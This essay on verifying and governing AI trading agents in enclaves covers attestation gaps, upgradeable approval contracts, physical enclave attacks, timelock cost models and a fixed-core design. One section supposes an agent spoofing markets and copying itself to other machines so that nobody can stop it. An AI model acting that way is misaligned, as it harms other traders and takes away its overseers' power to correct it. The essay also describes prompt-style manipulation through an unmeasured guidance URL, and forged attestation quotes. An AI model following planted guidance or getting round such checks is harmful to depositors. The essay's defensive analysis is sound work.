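The trading agent's quote does not show which code the key manager is running. The quote identifies the key manager by a hash of its root public key, and Phala says this prevents anyone from silently substituting another key manager. It does rule out one with different keys, but an upgraded version that inherits the root key has the same public key and therefore the same identity. To learn which code holds the keys, the lender has to request the key manager's own quote and compare it with the contract's list, which is a separate step in Phala's checklist.

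One good reason to allow these upgrades is that they can fix security flaws. According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), the security researcher Rahul Saxena reported in January 2026 that dstack's library for checking quotes never verified the identity of the Quoting Enclave, the component that signs them. A verifier could therefore have accepted a quote from an unauthorised signer. Phala classed the flaw as critical, corrected it within weeks and found no sign of exploitation. zkSecurity had left most of this library outside its review and recommended a separate audit. The cloud service's customers got the repair without having to do anything, which was convenient but also means that Phala can change the platform under their agents without their involvement.

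The key manager also has unmeasured inputs. It reads a blockchain to learn which code is approved, and Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* says that a dishonest data provider could give it a false blockchain state. In one version of the software, the settings Phala lists for the key manager include the addresses of the provider and the contract. If the key manager's measurement doesn't cover these addresses, whoever sets them could direct it to their own contract, with a different list of approved code. The settings also include a safer option, a light client, which checks the blockchain data itself instead of trusting one provider.

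zkSecurity found a cruder version of this problem in dstack's default key manager, which was part of the introductory test setup. The key manager had no approval policy and returned the original keys regardless of the compose hash. A host could therefore add a line to the pre-launch script that printed the agent's secrets, and the altered machine would still receive them. Phala added a warning to the documentation.

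### Replacing the approval contract

Phala deploys the approval contract, DstackKms, behind a proxy, so its owner can replace the code without changing the address. Even if a lender had read the original contract and found its rules satisfactory, the new code might approve every program it receives without adding any entries to the list. The blockchain would record the replacement, but a lender watching only for new entries would miss it.

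dstack doesn't require a contract at all. An operator who hosts the system can choose a component called auth-simple, which according to dstack's description reads the approved images and applications from an ordinary configuration file and is meant for production use. Anyone who can edit that file can approve new code, and the public has no record of it.

The owner of an upgradeable contract can give up the power to replace it. DstackKms uses a common design called UUPS, in which the function that switches to new code first runs a permission check. A reply in *What is the correct way to turn off upgradeability*, a discussion on the forum of the contract library OpenZeppelin, suggests one last upgrade to a version whose check always fails, so that nobody can switch the code again.

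Transferring ownership to an address that can't sign has the same effect if only the owner can authorise upgrades. The firm can do this to its own DstackApp contract but not to the cloud service's DstackKms, which Phala owns. To freeze both layers, a firm would have to host its own key manager and also give up every power over it, including the power to change its settings.

### A verifier's procedure

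The lender can look for all these routes in the same way:

1. **List everything that affects the agent's behaviour.** Start from the source code and configuration file, and note every file, setting, download, message, database and outside service that the agent reads.
2. **Mark each item as measured or unmeasured.** The test is whether the quote would be different if the item changed. For an image tag or a web address, apply the test to what it points to.
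3. **Find out who can write to each unmeasured item.** Include administrators, hosting companies and anyone who can reset their passwords. Then check whether the measured code limits the damage, for example by verifying a digest or capping payments.
4. **Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every layer that releases the keys.** For dstack these are the operating-system list, the key manager and the contracts. Continue until every remaining power belongs to a party the lender can name, or to nobody.
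5. **Reduce the claim.** Strike out whatever the people found in steps 3 and 4 could do, and say whether the lender would get notice or find a trace.

Step 1 takes the most work, because the later tests can't catch an item missing from the list. Such an omission was the weakness in Phala's proof. It helps to search the code for every place where it opens a file or a network connection.

### The procedure applied to the trading agent

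Suppose the firm runs its trading agent on Phala's cloud service. It has pinned the image by digest, published the source, and transferred its DstackApp contract to an address that can't sign. It announces that nobody, including itself, can change the agent. The configuration file permits two settings. One is a password for a market-data service run by an unconnected company. The other, `STRATEGY_URL`, is the planted flaw. It holds the address of a web page of trading guidance, which the agent downloads for its language model every time it starts.

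In step 1, the lender lists the image, the configuration file, both settings, the page of guidance, the market data, the language model and the record of open positions on the encrypted disk. Step 2 shows that the quote covers only the image and the configuration file.

Step 3 reveals the flaw, which is that the firm can edit the page the agent reads or change the setting so that it reads another one. Suppose the firm issues a worthless token, offers it for sale, and writes guidance that praises it. The agent buys the token with the $1 million, signing every trade itself. The wallet key never leaves the enclave, the quote matches the published build, and nobody has added anything to the approved list. Anyone can see the trades on the blockchain, but not why the agent made them.

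In step 4 the lender confirms that nobody owns the DstackApp contract, but finds that Phala controls DstackKms and the key manager. Phala's changes to either list would at least be public.

After step 5, the accurate claim is much narrower. The firm can't read the wallet key or replace the program, but it can change the agent's trading instructions at any restart, without notice. Phala can approve an operating system or key manager that could take the key, and the approval would leave a public trace.

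How much this costs the lender depends on the measured code. If the code rejects any trade more than 1% worse than the market price and makes at most ten trades a day, bad guidance can cause a loss of at most about 10% of the wallet per day. Suppose, as before, that the lender needs two days to notice and check the trades and three days to get its money back. The agent could make 50 bad trades in that time, which would leave $1 million × 0.99^50, or about $605,000, still enough to cover a $500,000 loan. The loan stays covered only if the market price comes from a source that the firm can't influence and the lender is watching the trades.

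The firm can no longer remove the flaw, because it lost the ability to approve a corrected configuration file when it gave up ownership of the contract. It has to launch a second agent and ask depositors to move. The new agent's code could include a digest of the guidance and reject any text that doesn't match it. If the guidance is a trade secret, the firm could publish only the digest and show the text to the lender in private. The lender should go through the five steps before the firm gives up ownership of the second contract.

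## What is lost without updates, and what a partly fixed design recovers

The lender might prefer a second agent that nobody can update, since the firm would then have no power over it. But the firm also could not respond when the hardware, the market or the available models change.

### The 2025 attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on server enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server and use cheap equipment. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack's device costs less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the cost of the other two attacks and the time they take.

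| Attack | Equipment | Time | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Not given | Read and write access to SGX enclave memory; also works on AMD's SEV |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | The attestation key of an SGX server |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | The attestation key of an SGX or TDX server; signing keys from an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine |

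A leaked attestation key is the worst of these losses, because whoever has it can sign a quote for any program. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They report in *TEE.fail* that they could break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

Software updates can't remove the weakness, because it comes from the way server chips encrypt memory. Intel chose this method so that enclaves could use up to a terabyte of memory, and told the researchers that no microcode update can change it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait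 for robust hardware fixes.

Operators therefore had to change their own systems, if they could. Secret Network replaced its seed and closed the network to new nodes. Phala (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX, which it called "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later TEE.fail broke TDX too. SCRT Labs, also called Secret Labs, responded by launching Proof of Cloud with Phala and other companies. Proof of Cloud members check that each other's servers are in data centres. Secret Network added support for machines validated this way in *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25*.

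Some systems needed no change. Flashbots wrote that the attacks did not affect BuilderNet, its block-building network, because operators may use only approved cloud providers and the network checks their internet addresses. The researchers had attacked a laboratory copy. So the attacks were urgent mainly for systems that accepted machines from anywhere.

That creates a problem for a trading firm that is about to give up ownership of its DstackApp contract. If the contract lets the agent run on any machine, someone with a vulnerable server could presumably forge a quote and ask the key manager for the wallet key. If it names three machines, a forged quote from a fourth won't work, but the agent is lost once all three wear out. An owner could add a machine when one breaks or tighten the list after an attack, but without an owner, the firm's original choice can't be changed.

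The lender can improve some checks even when the agent's code is frozen, because the enclave needs no new code. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing the chip's unique number. The lender compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about 5 milliseconds. A stolen attestation key doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The lender still has to trust the organisation to keep intruders away from the machine. A frozen agent can't add this check to its own decision about whether to pass its key to another enclave, because the frozen code makes that decision.

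Ordinary security patches divide in the same way. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) covers four disclosures. Two concern the TDX module and the processor's microcode, which the host can update without changing a frozen agent's image. The other two concern Intel's quote-verification library and its guest software, neither of which Flashbots uses. An agent with the faulty library in its image would need a new image, and therefore a new hash, to remove it.

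### Azure's four weeks' notice

Hardware can also become unavailable on a date set by the cloud provider. BuilderNet ran on Microsoft Azure's fifth-generation TDX machines. According to Flashbots' *Engineering Sync Readout* (2025), Azure gave users only four weeks' notice to move to the sixth generation by 12 September 2025, after which the old machines would no longer start or restart.

In late August, about one in six of the replacement machines had an outdated version of the component that loads Intel's TDX software, so their attestations failed. The BuilderNet team tested a workaround and considered whether to patch its current release or finish a new one. Over the following weeks Azure updated its machines, attestation began to work, and BuilderNet migrated. The new machines were slower at computing and disk access in early tests, which Flashbots described as incomplete. Two months after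 the deadline, Microsoft's post *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum* (simranparkhe, 2025) still described the new generation as a preview.

BuilderNet could adapt because its operators could install new software and change their verification settings. An agent whose only copy of the wallet key was sealed to one chip would have lost the wallet. Even an agent with an update path could have missed the deadline. With the 30-day delay that L2BEAT requires at its highest stage, a release queued on the day the four-week notice arrived would have taken effect two days late.

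Wilde, Briongos and colleagues write in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) that no commercial enclave design offers secure updates or migrations that preserve an enclave's stored data. Developers have to build their own, as Secret Network and dstack did. Wilde and colleagues built a general version, Keyfort, for enclaves on RISC-V, an open processor design. After an update, its firmware keeps only one version active and rejects all older ones. This would stop someone from restarting version 1 of the trading agent to extract the wallet key under its old rules. With up to 16 kilobytes of stored data, an update interrupts the enclave for about 10 milliseconds, and a move to another device interrupts it for 0.7 seconds. But Keyfort is a research toolkit for cars and small devices, so a firm renting a cloud server can't use it yet.

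### Compound's seven-day wait

In 2021, a delay in fixing a publicly known bug was costly for Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. Its token holders had approved an update that changed how the service paid out rewards in its own token, COMP. The new code used "greater than" where it needed "greater than or equal to", so when the update took effect at the end of September, some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned.

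Everyone could see the mistake within hours, but nobody could stop the payments. A proposal to change the code needed about two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. Compound also had a guardian that could pause borrowing and some other functions, but not the rewards. The faulty contract held about 280,000 COMP, worth roughly $80 million. A few days later, while the repair was still pending, someone used a public function to move about 200,000 more COMP into the same contract. The repair took effect more than a week after the faulty update. Some recipients returned their tokens after Compound's founder offered them a 10% reward.

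The loss fell on the project's token reserve, and users' deposits were never at risk. The faulty update had gone through the same waiting period that later delayed its repair. No reviewer or voter caught the error in that time, so a delay doesn't guarantee that people will find a mistake.

### Models that fall behind

An agent that can't change its model slowly falls behind the best models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. An agent frozen with GPT-5 on the day of that model's release would therefore have been 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-4 (125.8) and o1 (142.3), which came out 21 months apart. In September 2026, Epoch put the recent trend at about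 14 points a year.

A more immediate problem for a frozen agent that calls a model over the internet is that the model company will eventually withdraw the model named in the agent's code, and the agent's calls will then return errors.

The firm can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, inside the enclave, but it would start a little behind the best models. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Its early 2026 comparison of Chinese and American models found an average gap of seven months, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. At 14 points a year, a lag of three to seven months is worth about 4 to 8 points. Freezing the model for two years would add another 28 points, so most of the disadvantage would come from the freeze.

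How much an agent loses without updates depends on its job. A frozen model does not get worse at sorting invoices. A trading agent, though, competes with other traders who can upgrade, and the people trying to trick it can upgrade too.

### When nobody can correct the agent

The agent may also behave badly even when its machine works and its model is up to date. Suppose it finds that it can move prices in its favour by placing large orders and cancelling them before they execute, which is illegal in many markets. The exchange complains, and the firm agrees that the agent has to stop. If the agent can't be updated, the firm can only switch off the machine, which strands the depositors' money. If the machine belongs to someone else, or the agent has copied itself to other machines, the firm may not be able to do even that. The firm also couldn't comply if a court ordered it to correct the code.

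The people harmed here are other traders, who never read the agent's code or agreed to deal with it. An exit window doesn't help them, because they have nothing to withdraw.

### A commitment that can be broken at a cost

Economists have studied a similar choice in monetary policy. A government that wants low inflation may promise it, but is then tempted to break the promise because unexpected inflation can briefly raise employment. Workers and firms foresee this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. One remedy is to give control of interest rates to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This makes the promise believable, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

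Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) asks what happens if the government can overrule the banker, but only at a cost *c*. If *c* is zero, the government overrules whenever it likes and nobody believes the promise. If *c* is infinite, the banker never has to yield, even in a disaster. Lohmann showed that the best *c* lies between the two. In ordinary times the cost of overruling exceeds the benefit, so the banker follows her own judgement. When a shock is severe enough to make overruling worthwhile, she yields just enough to prevent it, so the government never incurs *c*.

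An agent whose developer can sign any update is like a banker whom the government can overrule at no cost, and a frozen agent is like one whom nobody can overrule. A timelock falls somewhere in between. In Lohmann's model, the cost of overruling the banker is the same in every case, so the government can credibly threaten to do it only when the stakes are high. A timelock's delay, by contrast, does almost no harm when the update is trivial and the most harm in an emergency, when money is disappearing every day.

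The firm could get closer to Lohmann's arrangement by posting a bond. It could then skip the wait at any time, but would forfeit a fixed sum to the depositors if it did. No fixed sum deters theft while still allowing honest emergency repairs if both involve the same $1 million. A $900,000 bond wouldn't stop a theft that pays $1 million, and a $1.1 million bond would make an honest repair that saves $1 million too expensive. The bond works better if the firm gets it back when an agreed referee confirms that the update was harmless, but the depositors then have to trust the referee.

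### How long should the delay be?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these costs trade off. Suppose people discover *b* serious bugs in the agent each year, and each one costs *L* if someone exploits it. A fix waits *d* days before it takes effect, and exploitation takes *t* days on average. There is also a yearly chance *a* that the firm, or a thief with the firm's powers, issues an abusive update. The value at risk is *V*, and users need *e* days on average to withdraw it. The expected loss per year is

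Loss = bL(1 − exp(−d/t)) + aV exp(−d/e)

The first term is the loss from waiting for a fix. If exploitation is equally likely on every day, the chance that it happens before the fix rises with the delay d as 1 − exp(−d/t). The second term is the loss from an abusive update, which takes the share of the money still in the agent after d days, exp(−d/e). This share replaces the lender's single exit window with an average over many users, some of whom leave quickly.

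In the first column of figures, b and a are both 0.5, L and V are both $1 million, t is 30 days and e is 5 days. In the second, only a changes, to 0.1, to represent a firm with more to lose from stealing.

| Delay before an update | Yearly loss if a = 0.5 | Yearly loss if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 day | $426,000 | $98,000 |
| 3 days | $322,000 | $102,000 |
| 7 days | $227,000 | $129,000 |
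| 11 days | $209,000 | $165,000 |
| 30 days | $317,000 | $316,000 |
| No updates ever | $500,000 | $500,000 |

When users can leave faster than attackers exploit bugs (e < t), the best delay is

d = ln(aVt / bLe) ÷ (1/e − 1/t)

For a = 0.5, the best delay is ln 6 ÷ (1/5 − 1/30), or about 10.8 days. The two extremes cost the same only because bL and aV happen to be equal. For a = 0.1, the best delay is about one day, and it saves less than $2,000 compared with no delay. If a is below about 0.08, the formula gives a negative delay, so any delay costs more than it saves. A lender should therefore want quick repairs if it trusts the firm and a delay of about a week and a half if it doesn't.

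The result depends heavily on t, the average time attackers take to exploit a bug. If t is 3 days instead of 30 and a is reset to 0.5, a four-day delay costs $593,000 a year. That is worse than either extreme, because attackers exploit the bug before the fix takes effect, while many users are still too slow to escape an abusive update.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that a public delay can shorten t. When the firm queues a repair and publishes its source, as the lender wants, attackers can compare the old and new versions and find the bug. The firm could queue only the update's hash and publish the source later, but then the lender couldn't check the update during the wait.

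The model has no emergency path either. A power to pause trading would reduce L without increasing a, as long as it couldn't also block withdrawals. A power to install new code immediately would bring back the risk of abuse that the delay was supposed to reduce.

The model also treats a as fixed, although a firm has less reason to try a theft if it knows most of the money will be gone in 11 days. This makes long delays look worse than they are. The model may also overstate the losses from freezing, since Compound's bug arrived in an update and an agent that never changes gets no new bugs. But it leaves out hardware retirement, an ageing AI model and harm to outsiders, which all count against freezing. These omissions don't obviously cancel out, so the 11 days shouldn't be read as a recommendation.

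The model also fails for property that users can't withdraw. tee_hee_he's followers had no deposits to withdraw, so e was in effect infinite. The second term therefore stays at aV no matter how long the delay is, and only a complete ban on updates removes it.

### A small core that stays fixed

The firm doesn't have to apply one rule to the whole agent. Most of the reasons to update concern the language model, its prompts and the code that talks to exchanges. Most of the lender's fears concern the wallet key and the money. A partly fixed design puts the key, the spending limits and the update rule into a small program that nobody can change, and leaves everything else replaceable. A trade would work like this:

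1. The replaceable part, which includes the model, decides on a trade and sends it to the core. It runs in a separate compartment and can't read the core's memory.
2. The core checks the trade against its fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations and a limit on daily spending.
3. If the trade satisfies the rules, the core signs it with the wallet key. Otherwise it refuses and records the attempt.
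4. When the firm wants a new model, it submits the hash to the core. The core publishes the hash, waits for whatever period its rules require, and then admits the new version to the compartment.

The lender has to read only the core, which can be short, and only once. The firm can replace a failing model without giving the new one the wallet key.

The daily limit can be based on how quickly the lender can recover its money. Suppose the wallet contains $1 million, the loan is $500,000, and the lender needs two days to notice a problem and three to get its money back. The agent can lose $500,000 over those five days and still repay the loan, so the limit should be at most $500,000 ÷ 5 = $100,000 a day. The core can count the full amount of every trade against the limit, as if the agent had given the money away. This is crude and would restrict an agent that trades often. But the core doesn't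 need to know market prices, so it won't break when an exchange changes its price format.

In the cost model, suppose a lower limit of $20,000 a day keeps the loss from any bad model to $100,000 over five days. If the replaceable part still averages one serious bug and one abusive update every two years, its best delay is still about 11 days, and its yearly loss falls to about $21,000. Suppose also that the core, which is much smaller, has a bug that empties the wallet once in 20 years. Freezing the core then adds $50,000 a year, for a total of $71,000, compared with $209,000 for an agent that is updated as a whole after the same delay. The advantage disappears if the core has such a bug more often than about once in five years, so the core has to stay small.

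In the same model, allowing changes to the core after a delay of about 25 days would cost about $32,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for freezing it, because nearly all users would have left before an abusive change took effect. However, the lender would have to keep watching for announcements, and a 25-day wait would be little use against a bug that thieves had already found.

The core can also run as a smart contract, with the enclave holding only a key that lets it request payments. If the processor failed or its machine type was retired, depositors could still recover their money, provided that the contract returned deposits after, say, 30 days without a request. Someone who extracted the enclave's key in a physical attack could take at most the daily limit each day until the depositors noticed, rather than the whole wallet at once.

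### What a new model could still do

A harmful model can still lose money within the limits. At $100,000 a day, it could empty the $1 million wallet in ten days by making losing trades with an accomplice on a permitted exchange. The daily limit only slows the theft, so someone has to be watching. The core could also refuse any trade that would leave less cash than the agent owes, which would protect the lender even if it isn't watching. But with a $500,000 loan, half the wallet would have to sit idle.

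The new model could also do nothing, which would leave the lender unpaid if repayments have to wait for the model to propose them. The core should therefore repay a loan at the lender's request, without input from the model. It can do this only with cash, because selling the agent's other holdings requires the exchange code, which is in the replaceable part.

Spending rules don't cover what the agent says or reveals. A new model could pass a customer's trading plans to a competitor, mislead counterparties, or promise terms that the core will later block. The core could withhold some secrets from the model, but then the model couldn't use them. A rule such as one post every half hour would do little to protect an agent like tee_hee_he, whose main asset was its Twitter account, because a single post could do the damage.

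### Designs that people have built

Blockchain developers already use fixed cores. Tornado Cash's frozen pools were in effect a fixed core, so the attacker who took over the project's governance in 2023 couldn't reach the money in them. Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum, made the core contracts of its 2021 version unchangeable and kept many convenience functions in separate contracts that developers can replace. Its token holders can switch on a protocol fee, but the core limits it to between a tenth and a quarter of the fees traders pay. This is quite close to a replaceable decision-maker inside fixed limits, although here the decision-maker is a group of voters.

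For enclaves, the nearest design is the framework by Dauterman and colleagues, in which a sealed program logs each new version of the application before running it in a sandbox. They note that companies holding cryptocurrency for customers can no longer patch bugs if they lock themselves out of their own machines to guard against later break-ins. The framework avoids this problem, but it is a research prototype, and it records changes without limiting what the new code may do. To serve as the trading agent's core, it would have to keep the wallet key outside the sandbox and check every payment itself.

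Signing services such as Turnkey already apply spending rules before they sign, whichever model makes the request. Their customers can normally edit those rules, so a lender gets a fixed limit only if the customer has given up that ability. Safe, a widely used smart-contract wallet, has an add-on that lets another key spend up to an allowance, which renews after a set period. The wallet's owners can change the allowance, so the lender's protection again depends on who they are.

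tee_hee_he had a fixed program and a model that an outside service could have replaced, but nothing checked what a substitute might post. No AI agent in public use seems to combine a frozen core, spending limits and a delayed rule for replacing the model, although each of these parts exists separately.
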